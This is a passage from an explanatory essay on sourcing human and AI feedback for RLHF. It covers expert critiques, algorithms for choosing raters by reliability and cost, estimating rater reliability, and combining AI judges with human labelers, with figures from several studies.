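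Fine-tuning worked far better. The proxy learned to write critiques and scores like the expert's, and it was robust enough that the researchers updated it at fixed intervals, every 250 to 800 steps, instead of waiting for over-optimization. In the story setting, the smallest version began with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000. Starting with fewer critiques would not necessarily have saved money, because the first few made the story proxy agree with the expert less than before, and it took thousands to undo that drop.

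Another experiment supports collecting fresh feedback. Ye and Benton took the story proxies from successive rounds and used each to train a new policy from scratch. Training with the second or third proxy, which had learned from critiques of both the original model's stories and later ones, recovered the full gain, but training with the first, which had learned only from critiques of the original model's stories, did not. All the proxies matched the expert's judgments about equally well on the original model's stories, so testing them only on those stories would not have revealed the difference.

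### Why written feedback beat bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story proxy on the expert's numbers alone. They gave it as much data as the largest fine-tuning run used, more than six times as much as the smallest, but the policy still over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again on the latest stories, but that agreement soon collapsed.

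The likely reason is that a score doesn't show what the expert disliked. If one story gets 70 and another 55, the difference could come from the clichés, the plot or the length, and the proxy can fit the data with any feature that happens to go with low scores. If it relies on the wrong feature, its predictions fail when the policy starts to write differently. A critique that points to a plot hole leaves fewer possible explanations for the low score.

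However, the proxy trained on scores produced a number directly, while the other proxies wrote out their reasoning first, so some of the advantage may come from that reasoning. Another result still suggests that the written feedback contains most of the information. When Ye and Benton hid the scores and trained the proxy only on the critiques, it recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as when it learned from both. This would be convenient for human experts, since many people find it easier to explain what is wrong with a piece of work than to decide between a score of 62 and one of 65.

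These savings are estimates from two tasks, with only one or two training runs for each method. The expert model also scored each policy's improvement, so a fault it could not detect would not have lowered any policy's result. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model's feedback, though variable, simplifies real experts' preferences. A human panel would apply several standards, and no single person could write thousands of critiques without getting tired.

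### Cost, scarcity and narrow viewpoint

At the rates advertised in October 2026, an attorney's hour costs about seven times a generalist's. Ye and Benton propose asking experts less often. Suppose an expert needs half an hour to assess a research plan and charges $120 an hour. Scoring 100,000 plans would cost $6 million, and a method that needs a tenth as many scores would cost $600,000. That is still a lot for one narrow skill, but a developer might pay it if the skill matters. A developer can also use raters' prices and reliability to calculate whether a given comparison should go to an expert or to several cheaper raters.

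The scarcity of experts is harder to assess. xAI's recruiters were overwhelmed, yet the data firms point to the size of their pools, and the job market has helped them. Many of the professionals Dzieza interviewed had lost work to AI and needed the money. That also lets the firms offer them worse terms. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then offered the same work at $16. Another worker, a retail expert, saw the time allowed for each task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked a chatbot to help write prompts that would defeat the model. The firms forbid this and try to screen it out because they sell verified human expertise, but a client who pays for an expert working under such conditions may still get another model's opinion.

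The supply of qualified experts also shrinks as the policy improves. In a passage that Longreads excerpts, Dzieza argues that any particular job will last only until machines can imitate the work, and that experts will eventually "run out of skills to sell". A developer therefore has to reconsider whom to ask as training continues, because a junior accountant who is expert enough to judge one checkpoint may not be expert enough to judge the next.

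Experts can also have a narrow view of what makes an answer good. A lawyer can tell whether a letter states the law correctly, but the client is the better judge of whether it makes sense to them. The story experiment is an extreme case, because a single model supplied all the expert opinion. Its instructions included a general dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings, so a policy that met its standards had learned one critic's taste, which many readers may not share.

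The data firms' practice suggests defining expertise more broadly. Dzieza found listings for chefs, police sergeants, rental-counter clerks and experts in the humor of North American teenagers, and xAI hired comedians. On this view, the person who deals with a kind of problem every day is the expert on it, with or without a doctorate. This is a sensible way to recruit, but two chefs may still disagree about a recipe as much as any two members of the public. A developer can at least ask the lawyer whether the letter is right and the client whether it is clear, but then has to decide how much each answer should count.

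## Choose the rater for each comparison by calculation

A developer that employs both tax advisers and ordinary raters can choose which group judges each comparison. Research on rater selection makes this choice by calculation, on the assumption that raters share one idea of what makes an output good and differ only in how reliably they recognize it, which is measured by β in the choice formula. An algorithm uses each rater's β to predict how much the reward model would learn from their answer, sometimes also taking their price into account, and sends the comparison to the rater with the best predicted result. This can help a developer choose between an adviser and a trainee, but not between people who want different things from an answer.

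### Earlier work on choosing annotators

Early active learning methods assumed a single annotator who was always available, never tired and never wrong, so they only had to choose which item to label next. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) compares about 60 methods with more realistic assumptions, such as annotators who make mistakes or charge different amounts. These methods sort items into categories rather than compare outputs, but researchers developing them had already met most of the problems that later came up in RLHF.

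One problem is finding out which annotators are good at which kinds of items. Donmez and Carbonell had annotators label a few typical items and state how confident they were, then assumed that a confident annotator would do well on similar items. Yan and colleagues estimated the correct labels and each annotator's accuracy together, using each estimate to improve the other.

Another problem is the order of the decisions. Choosing the item first and then the annotator takes less computation, but it may pick an item that nobody can label well. Choosing both at once avoids this but requires an estimate of every annotator's performance on every item, and a bad estimate then distorts the choice of item as well as annotator.

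Herde and colleagues also distinguish annotators whose performance stays constant from those who improve with practice or get worse through boredom. A few of the older methods allowed for such changes, including one by Donmez and colleagues in which each annotator's accuracy could change slightly at every step. The four main papers on rater selection for reward models all assume that a rater's β stays the same.

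### Ask the most reliable rater

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, start from the fact that people specialize. In their model, β depends on the comparison as well as the rater. Each rater has a specialty, β is highest for pairs at its center, and it falls toward zero for pairs further away. Their selection rule gives each comparison to the rater with the highest β for that pair:

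rater = argmax_i β_i(a, b)

Here a and b are the two outputs, β_i(a, b) is rater i's reliability on that pair, and argmax_i means the rater i for whom the value is greatest.

They tested the rule on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk, with comparisons from four simulated raters. When the algorithm picked raters at random, the trained systems' final scores averaged 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always asked the most reliable rater, the scores averaged 756 and 890. Each average covers only five runs, and the balancing scores varied widely between runs, so the walking result is much stronger evidence.

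The simulation also gave the algorithm each rater's exact β for every pair, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge nobody could look up for real people. The simulation's scores therefore show how much a developer might gain from perfect knowledge of its raters, not what it would gain in practice.

### Ask whoever would most reduce the error

The most reliable rater is not always the best one to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a rater who never makes mistakes and always picks output A over output B. These picks show that A is better, but not by how much. A less reliable rater who usually picks A but sometimes picks B provides more information, because frequent mistakes suggest that the two outputs are close in quality.

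The size of the gap matters because a change to the policy might improve its answers on one kind of prompt and harm them on another. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how large the gain and the loss are. The reward model has to predict both sizes, and a list of which outputs are better doesn't provide them.

Barnett's team use an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, called its belief. For a given pair, it considers each rater in turn and works out how the belief would change if that rater picked A and if that rater picked B. It then averages the error that would remain, weighting the two cases by how likely they are, and selects the rater with the lowest average:

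β* = argmin_β E[error of the belief after a label from a rater with reliability β]

E is the average over possible answers and reward functions. The error can be the mean squared distance between the believed and true parameters of the reward function, or the log loss, which is high when the true parameters have low probability under the belief.

Their test used imaginary restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they served vegan food. The 21 simulated raters had β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. The algorithm learned from 100 comparisons, and the researchers repeated the test 100 times with different true preferences. The algorithm learned more accurately than three simpler rules: always asking the most reliable rater, picking a rater at random, and always asking a rater with β = 1.

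The algorithm selected raters with lower β as learning went on. At first, the main task was to learn which restaurants were better, and reliable raters can establish that quickly. Less reliable raters became more useful later, when the task was to learn how much better those restaurants were. Barnett and colleagues assumed that every rater's β was known in advance.

### How much one label teaches

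A short formula shows when a less reliable rater is worth asking. For a pair with a given quality gap, one label carries this much information about the size of the gap:

I = β²p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the rater picks the better output. Statisticians call I the Fisher information. After n labels, the typical error in the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nI), so doubling the information per label has the same effect as doubling the number of labels. The factor β² is large for reliable raters because their picks respond sharply to small differences. The factor p(1 − p) is greatest when the pick is a toss-up and close to zero when it is nearly certain, since a pick that everyone could have predicted teaches nothing.

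Take a novice with β = 0.5 and an expert with β = 5:

| Quality gap | Novice picks the better output | Information per novice label | Expert picks the better output | Information per expert label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 0.049 | 99.995% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.062 | 73% | 4.9 |

With the wide gap, the expert picks the worse output about once in 22,000 comparisons. Another correct pick from the expert therefore adds little information, and the novice's label carries about 43 times as much. With the narrow gap, the novice is nearly guessing while the expert is right 73% of the time, so one expert label carries as much information as about 79 of the novice's. For these two people, the novice's label becomes the more informative one when the gap exceeds about 1.2.

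The formula also gives the ideal rater for any pair. A label carries the most information when β times the gap is about 2.4, which means the rater picks the better output about 92% of the time. A label from someone who is right 99% or 73% of the time carries a little under half as much. As a policy's outputs become closer in quality, every rater's accuracy falls toward 50% and their labels carry more information about the gap, but the most reliable raters' labels gain by far the most. Labels from a rater who was right 92% of the time can become at most about three times as informative, while labels from the expert in the table become more than 4,000 times as informative.

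**Experts therefore become more valuable as outputs get closer in quality.** Price changes the result only moderately. Even if an expert costs seven times as much per label, as the attorneys' advertised rates might suggest, the expert in this example is the better buy for gaps below about 0.8.

One limit on the case for novices is that information here measures how well a label reveals the *size* of the gap. If the developer only needs to know which output is better, one expert label on the wide gap is almost certain to be right, while a novice label is wrong 27% of the time.

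The second condition is that the novice's mistakes follow the choice formula, becoming rarer as the gap grows. The rater who notices only polish doesn't meet this condition, and an algorithm that assumes the formula would treat that rater's picks as evidence that a polished, wrong answer is better. On wide gaps, the novice's advantage comes entirely from the pattern of their mistakes, so it disappears if the algorithm models that pattern incorrectly.

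### The hidden utility bandit: whether to ask at all

Raters cost money, and asking them takes time that could be spent on something else. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes both in a problem called the hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull and tries to find the one that pays best. In the hidden utility bandit, the player can't see the payoffs and has to learn about them from raters.

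The problem has these parts:

- a set of items, each with a hidden utility, which is its true value;
- a set of arms, each of which produces items with fixed probabilities that the algorithm doesn't know;
- a set of raters, each with a known β and a known price;
- a method for drawing the pair of items that a rater compares, which in this work is random;
- a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which makes later utility count for less.

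At each step the algorithm does one of two things. It can pull an arm, in which case it receives an item and sees what it is, but not its utility. Or it can pay a rater to compare two items. The aim is to maximize the expected value of

u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

where u at each step is the item's utility or, if the algorithm asked a rater, minus the rater's price.

The paper's main example is a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. Suppose papers on applications have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, so its average relevance is 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The three types of paper rank in the same order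 in both cases, so the system has to learn how large the gaps in relevance are.

We can use the same numbers to work out when a question is worth asking. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to 8 and 6, and that asking a professor would take one day and reveal which is correct. Without asking, the system should recommend the first conference, for an average relevance of 5.8 a day. If it asks, it can recommend the better conference in either case, for an average of 5.9 on each remaining day. Asking means making no recommendation for one day and gaining 0.1 on each day afterwards, so it is worthwhile only if there are more than 59 days in total.

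Real cases have too many possible answers and sequences to work out by hand. The algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, keeps probability estimates of the utilities and of what each arm produces. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures that fit these estimates and takes the action with the best average result. Unlike Barnett's rule, which considers only the next answer, the algorithm plans several steps ahead and has the option of asking nobody.

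Freedman and colleagues tested Active Teacher Selection on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the only penalty for asking them was the lost recommendation. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest average discounted utility and learned the most accurate relevance scores. It beat baselines that mixed questions and recommendations at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. Those baselines roughly match how developers use RLHF when they collect all their labels in advance.

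That comparison favors the new algorithm, because the baselines could ask only the professor with β = 0.01. Even when two categories differ in relevance by 7, this professor picks the better one 52% of the time. A fairer test of rater selection compared the algorithm with a version that could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time. This version usually failed to find the best conference. Since two of the three professors were almost useless, the result mostly shows the value of avoiding bad raters and is weaker evidence about choosing among competent ones.

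The researchers also suggest that the noisy professor is sometimes more informative, because the size of a gap is inferred from mistakes and the reliable professor makes none. This is true according to the information formula, but it has little practical effect here, because with β = 0.01, measuring a gap to within about one point would take some 40,000 answers, and each run had only 1,000 steps.

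A second experiment used three kinds of COVID-19 test as raters, each with a different price: a symptom survey (β = 0.36, estimated cost $1.20), an antigen test (β = 1.32, $42), and an RT-PCR laboratory test (β = 2.54, $62). The algorithm had to find the better of two vaccines while limiting infections. It found the better vaccine with few tests, whereas the baselines that explored for a fixed time ran many expensive ones. An algorithm that vaccinated at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more utility but never learned which vaccine worked better. So how often a developer should query raters depends on whether the developer values the knowledge itself or only the results during the trial.

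### Dual active learning: choosing the pair and the rater together

The bandit draws its pairs at random and gives each rater a single β for all subjects. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, select each comparison and its rater together. They also sort prompts into categories such as law, mathematics and music, and give rater j a separate reliability, β_j^(k), for each category k.

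The reward model is simple. A pretrained language model turns each output into a list of numbers, its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Labels are needed only to estimate the weights. For a pair of outputs, z is the difference between their two lists. The method records everything learned so far in a matrix H, which adds up the information from all earlier labels:

H = Σ β²p(1 − p) z zᵀ

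Each possible combination of pair and rater then gets the score

score = β²p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

The first factor is the information formula, with p calculated from the current estimate of the reward. The second is large when earlier labels provide little information about the way these two outputs differ. For example, if most earlier pairs differed in length, another pair that differs mainly in length gets a low score. Once the pair is fixed, the second factor is the same for every rater, so the choice of rater depends only on β²p(1 − p).

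The algorithm selects the combination with the highest score, collects the label, re-estimates the reward and repeats. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design. It is meant to shrink the whole region of plausible weights as fast as possible, rather than reduce uncertainty about one prediction. Liu and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions and with enough labels, no other way of choosing pairs and raters gives a smaller region.

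They also prove that the rater with the highest β is not always the most informative, which agrees with Barnett's experiments. They therefore suggest asking laypeople to judge some answers about law. This follows if laypeople make the same judgments as lawyers with more random error, but not if they can't see that a case is out of date, because then their mistakes provide no information about how serious the problem is.

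The researchers simulated 20 raters with β values drawn at random between 0 and 2 for each of five subjects. They allowed each method 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 comparisons. The table gives results when the algorithm updated its estimate after every label. Generalized variance measures the overall uncertainty of the five estimated weights, and the average error is their distance from the true weights.

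| What the method chose | Generalized variance (units of 10⁻¹¹) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 5.6 | 1.251 |
| Comparison only | 41.0 | 1.481 |
| Rater only | 2,570.8 | 2.162 |
| Neither (random) | 190,034.9 | 3.296 |

Generalized variance multiplies the uncertainty in all five directions, which makes the differences between methods look enormous. Its fifth root gives a typical variance per weight. Choosing both the comparison and the rater by calculation makes this variance about 8 times lower than choosing both at random, so a random method would need roughly 8 times as many labels to match it. Choosing the comparison lowers the variance by a factor of about 5.4, and choosing the rater as well lowers it by a further factor of about 1.5. The choice of comparison therefore matters more in this simulation, but choosing the rater too would still save a third of the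 labels.

Updating after every label took about 1,000 seconds per run. Selecting 100 combinations at a time cut this to under 18 seconds and raised the average error only to 1.348. Batches are also more practical with real raters, who can't wait for a new calculation after each answer.

The researchers then used real preferences from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds scored chatbot responses. The scores yielded 42,306 comparisons. The researchers grouped the raters into 14 clusters and the prompts into 22 topics. They took features from Gemma-7b-it, a small open model from Google, and allowed each method 5,000 labels.

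The new method's reward model was usually the most accurate on other test sets too. With batches of 50, it picked the better response in 90.6% of the easier cases from AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts, compared with 79.0% for random choice. The differences were smaller on programming tasks, with 58.0% against 53.4% for Python and 56.4% against 54.8% for Rust. With batches of 100, random choice did slightly better on Go programming tasks.

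A final test measured something closer to what a user would notice. For each prompt, the reward model chose one of two to four responses as the best, and the researchers looked up the score people had given it.

| What the method chose | Average human score, batches of 50 | Average human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Comparison only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
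| Rater only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Neither (random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing both the comparison and the rater did best in both columns, but beat random choice by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing only the comparison did worse than random in both columns, although it had produced most of the benefit in the simulation. Choosing only the rater did better than random with the smaller batches and slightly worse with the larger ones. The gain from rater selection on real data therefore looks small, and it seems to depend on choosing the comparison well at the same time. PRISM records only one preference for each comparison, so it can't show how another group would have judged the same pair.

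Liu and colleagues count labels rather than money, so their rule treats an attorney and a student as equally expensive. A developer could divide each score by the rater's price, which would combine their treatment of subjects with the bandit's treatment of cost, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Estimating β when nobody knows it

All these rules need β, and a developer can't read it off a résumé. Freedman and colleagues propose giving every rater the same pair, one for which the developer already knows which output is better. If a rater picks the better output with probability p, the choice formula gives

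β × gap = ln(p/(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The gap is the same for both, so the first rater's β is about 5.4 times the second's, even if nobody knows how large the gap is.

Relative values are enough to choose a rater. If the developer multiplies every β by the same number and divides the gap on a pair by that number, each rater's accuracy on the pair and the ranking of the raters stay the same. The developer needs the true scale only to compare a label's value with its price.

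In a simulation with two raters, whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061 after 1,000 random steps. The researchers call this accurate. The typical error is about 0.25, which is small enough to tell these two raters apart but very large compared with 0.01. People also remember their answers, so a developer can't show someone the same pair a hundred times and treat the picks as independent. The developer would have to use many pairs of similar difficulty, or estimate one β for a group of similar people.

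Errors of scale are easy to make. The three β values in the COVID-19 study correspond to accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93% if a healthy and an infected patient differ in utility by 1. But in the experiment, the utilities of symptoms ranged from 0.5 to 8. With a gap of 7.5, even the symptom survey would be right about 94% of the time, so the simulated tests were probably much more reliable than real ones.

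Dual active learning estimates β without a special test. Liu and colleagues look for the reward weights and β values that together make the recorded preferences most probable. This uses ordinary labels on many different pairs, but it needs an extra condition because doubling every β and halving every weight would fit the data equally well. For PRISM, they set β to 1 for all 14 groups on the first topic. This fixes the scale, but it also assumes that every group judges that topic equally well, which fixing the scale doesn't require.

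Another experiment used three open language models as raters because the data did not identify the people who had supplied the preferences. Each model's β values across five topics had to add up to 10, so a model could be better at some topics than others, but no model could have a higher average β than the rest. Restrictions like these prevent an algorithm from learning that one rater is better overall than another, which is often what a developer most wants to know.

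The researchers tested the effect of errors in β using simulations with true values between 0 and 2. They added random errors of up to 3 to the values used for selection, and performance remained stable. All the errors were overestimates, so the test doesn't cover the case where an algorithm underestimates a good rater and stops querying them. Freedman and colleagues also warn that if estimates of β are biased against certain groups, a system may query those groups too rarely and miss what they would have contributed.

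### What changes when the policy changes

None of these methods tracks a policy as it changes during training. In the hidden utility bandit, the items, the raters' β values and the probabilities with which each arm produces items stay fixed, which helps keep the planning manageable. An arm could therefore represent a language model only if the model's mix of outputs never changed. Dual active learning draws on a fixed set of conversations. Liu and colleagues also treat β as fixed, and they leave raters who change over time and a version for online training to future work.

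Nevertheless, we can infer from the formulas what a developer would have to update at each checkpoint, although none of the four papers tests this inference.

The developer would have to draw candidate comparisons from the new policy and estimate their quality gaps again, because p depends on those gaps. These estimates come from the reward model, which is least reliable on outputs unlike those in its training data. A wrong estimate can greatly reduce the information collected. If the reward model predicts a gap of 2 when the true gap is 0.2, the rule would send the pair to the novice with β = 0.5 and collect 0.062 units of information, when the expert would have supplied 4.9.

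A developer would also need to check each rater's β on the new outputs, because test pairs from the original model, like those in OpenAI's early quality checks, wouldn't show whether a rater can still judge longer or harder work. With 14 groups and 22 topics, there are 308 values of β, or 294 after fixing the first topic. Measuring an accuracy to within about five percentage points takes roughly 100 labels, so measuring each value separately would take more than 29,000 labels, nearly six times the budget in the PRISM experiment. A developer would have to use much broader groups and topics, or assume that most values change slowly.

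The record of past information, H, might carry over if the features stay the same and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Developers usually retrain the whole reward model, which changes the features, so they would have to recalculate H each time. Liu and colleagues note in their later survey that researchers have not fully studied how well such calculations work for deep networks. Prices may also change, because longer or more technical outputs take longer to judge.

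A simpler policy might capture much of the benefit: begin each round with experts, then move the pairs that turn out to have wide gaps to cheaper raters, provided those raters can see what separates the two outputs. Just after a checkpoint, the developer doesn't know whether a pair's gap is wide or narrow. If gaps of 2 and 0.2 are equally likely, an expert label carries about 2.5 units of information on average and a novice label about 0.06. The expert label is about 44 times as informative, which more than justifies a sevenfold difference in price.

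## Give most comparisons to AI judges and keep people for the rest

To use an AI judge in place of a human rater, a developer gives a language model a prompt, two outputs and a description of what makes an answer good, and the model picks the better output.

AI judges save time and money. Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2, and if each took three minutes, they took 50,000 hours in total. At the $50 an hour that Mercor offered generalists in 2026, the same work would cost $2.5 million. An AI judge does it for far less, doesn't get tired, and can judge a new checkpoint's outputs on the day they appear. The developer can also rewrite the judge's instructions or retrain it each time the policy changes, whereas people may need weeks of feedback to learn a new standard.

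AI labels can match human ones on summarization and dialogue, but it is much less certain that they can on specialized work, so most plans keep people for some of the labeling.

### Replace people, divide the comparisons, or help people judge

If AI judges replace people entirely, human judgment enters training only through the judges' instructions and what the judges learned earlier. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue for two arrangements that keep people involved. In hybridization, people and AI judges work separately, and the developer uses the judgment more likely to be right on each item. In rater assistance, a person makes the judgment with help from a model that points out flaws in the output or does some of the checking.

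Splitting comparisons between an AI judge and people can be more accurate than using either alone. Suppose an AI judge is right 95% of the time on the 70% of comparisons where it is confident, and 60% of the time on the rest, while people are right 80% of the time on all comparisons. The AI judge alone gets 84.5% right. If people take over the comparisons where it is unsure, the combination gets 90.5% right, and people judge only 30% of the comparisons.

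Giving people the comparisons the AI judge is unsure about helps only if people judge them better than it does. If the AI judge is unsure because the two outputs are almost equally good, people will be close to guessing too, and paying them adds very little.

AI assistance for raters may help where neither a person nor a model is reliable alone. For example, a model could find the court ruling that a legal answer misquotes, and a lawyer could decide whether the mistake matters. But people may trust the assistant too much or too little, which Bridgers and colleagues treat as one of the main design problems. If a rater accepts every suggestion, the rating adds nothing to the AI's judgment but still costs as much as any other human rating.

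They also think people have to stay involved as a matter of principle, because something is a human value only if people hold it. A commenter on their post objected that people are inconsistent, and that a good enough model could predict a committee's decision without the committee having to meet. Bridgers replied that someone would still have to check the predictions, and that values change over time. These are good reasons to keep testing an AI judge against people, but testing needs far fewer human labels than training does.

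### Finding the labels an AI judge probably got wrong

To divide comparisons well, a developer has to know where the AI judge is likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for comparisons where the judge's label doesn't fit the pattern of its other labels. Their method has five steps:

1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
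2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs. For each pair, the researchers subtract the score of the output that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose, and they sort the pairs by this difference.
4. They trust the labels with large positive differences, reverse those with large negative differences, and ask people about pairs near the point where the reversals stop.
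5. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, then repeat the process.

A reward model learns patterns that hold across many labels, so its scores can contradict individual labels in its training data. Suppose GPT-4o usually picks summaries that mention the writer's main problem, but in one pair it picks a summary that leaves the problem out. The reward model will probably score the rejected summary higher. The chosen summary's score minus the rejected one's is then negative, which suggests that GPT-4o made a mistake.

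The researchers have no correct labels for setting the cutoffs, so they look for bends in the curve of sorted differences. One bend, the "elbow", marks the edge of the trusted region. If the elbow is at a difference of 2, they reverse every label with a difference below −2 without asking anyone, and people start with the pairs at −2.

Human labels are few, so the AI labels can easily outweigh them. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues repeat each human label several times in the training data and leave out many of the doubtful AI labels. On conversations with an AI assistant, five rounds of human labeling raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with these precautions, but only to 75.8% without them. Repeating the process with no human labels gave 75.7%.

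In the main experiment, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on the assistant conversations from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers applied the method to a quarter of each dataset, and people labeled roughly a quarter of the pairs in that portion. The final reward model labeled the other three quarters of each dataset.

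Choosing pairs at random wastes most of the human effort. GPT-4o was right about three quarters of the time on the conversations, so people who label a random 6% of the pairs correct only about 1.5% of the dataset.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's outputs to those of a model without preference training.

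| Source of the labels | Assistant conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected pairs beat a full set of human labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues think their method filters out errors in the human labels. Alternatively, the reward model may have kept some of GPT-4o's preferences, and Claude may happen to share them.

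The accuracy figures are also surprisingly high. The conversations came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness project, where the company's reward model predicted at most 74% of raters' picks on helpfulness. The labels treated as correct in this experiment may therefore have been more consistent than ordinary raters' labels, and a developer with noisier labels can expect a smaller gain.

A more basic weakness of the method is that it catches occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If GPT-4o consistently picks the longer answer, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, so its scores match those labels. The pairs then land in the trusted region, where people check fewer than one in a thousand. If GPT-4o does correctly pick a short answer, the method may even reverse the label.

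### Why a second AI judge may not help

You can look for such habits by using several AI judges and asking people about the pairs on which the judges disagree. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and no pairs go to people because the judges never disagree.

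Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured how much models' choices resemble each other on a different task. They took 120 web documents in which people had highlighted sentences for their own purposes and asked 18 models to rank every sentence in each document by importance. They then compared equal-sized sets of sentences from readers and models.

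In a typical document, each set contained 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers' sets shared 4.1 sentences, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, shared 8.7. Some overlap arises because both members of a pair favor sentences in certain places or of a certain length. After correcting for this, the readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and the two models shared 2.8 more.

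Those two models were unusually similar. Across all pairs of models, the median agreement was 2.3 times that between two readers. The comparison also favored the models, because the researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they treated the two models' choices the same way as the readers', the gap halved.

Models also had an instruction and readers did not, which probably explains some of the remaining gap. This difference matters less for AI judges, since a developer would normally give them all the same instructions.

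The best models agreed with readers about as much as readers agreed with each other, and no model agreed detectably more. So one model may predict a reader's choices as well as a second reader could, but adding more models brings in fewer new opinions than adding more people. Newer models agreed with each other more than older ones did, although those in the study were also more often large commercial models.

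The effect may differ in size for AI judges, since choosing the better of two answers is a different task from highlighting. Still, it is a reason to be careful with agreement figures like the 84.3% among four AI judges of legal answers, because some of that agreement may come from shared habits.

### Judging research proposals

AI judges face a harder test when experts also find the task difficult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

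The benchmark contains 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. Researchers who were not in that discussion agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Based on the time allowed for each stage, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours, or nearly an hour for each pair in the benchmark.

Discussion did not make researchers agree more overall. On proposals written for the same question, agreement with people outside the discussion was 53% before it and 49% after. But among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Talking to a partner may have helped people judge when to be confident, for instance by revealing that they had misread something.

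The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the worst matched them about 41% of the time. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which suggests it was not just lucky. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

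Baig and colleagues found two causes of the errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they, like the researchers, had been warned not to.

The second problem affected pairs of proposals written for the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, so its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. This could matter in RLHF, where raters almost always compare answers to the same prompt. But the same tendency would do less harm when the developer wants the policy to answer the prompt, as is usually the case.

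In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments, while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Another reader pointed out that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models did little reasoning and could not search the web. The result is therefore evidence against replacing a careful panel with an AI judge, but weaker evidence against replacing a single expert who makes quick comparisons.

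### Training a judge on past decisions

None of the models in the main *TASTE* results had trained on thousands of researchers' decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, show how much such training can help. They sorted journals in eight fields into four prestige tiers, then fine-tuned models to predict the tier from a short description of a paper's research question and theory. The descriptions left out the methods, results and names of the authors and journal.

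In management research, they also gave the test to 48 journal editors and editorial board members and to 174 junior researchers. Guessing gives 25%.

| Who judged the management papers | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, average of 11 | 31.1% |
| Best frontier model | 38.8% |
| Individual editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
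| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

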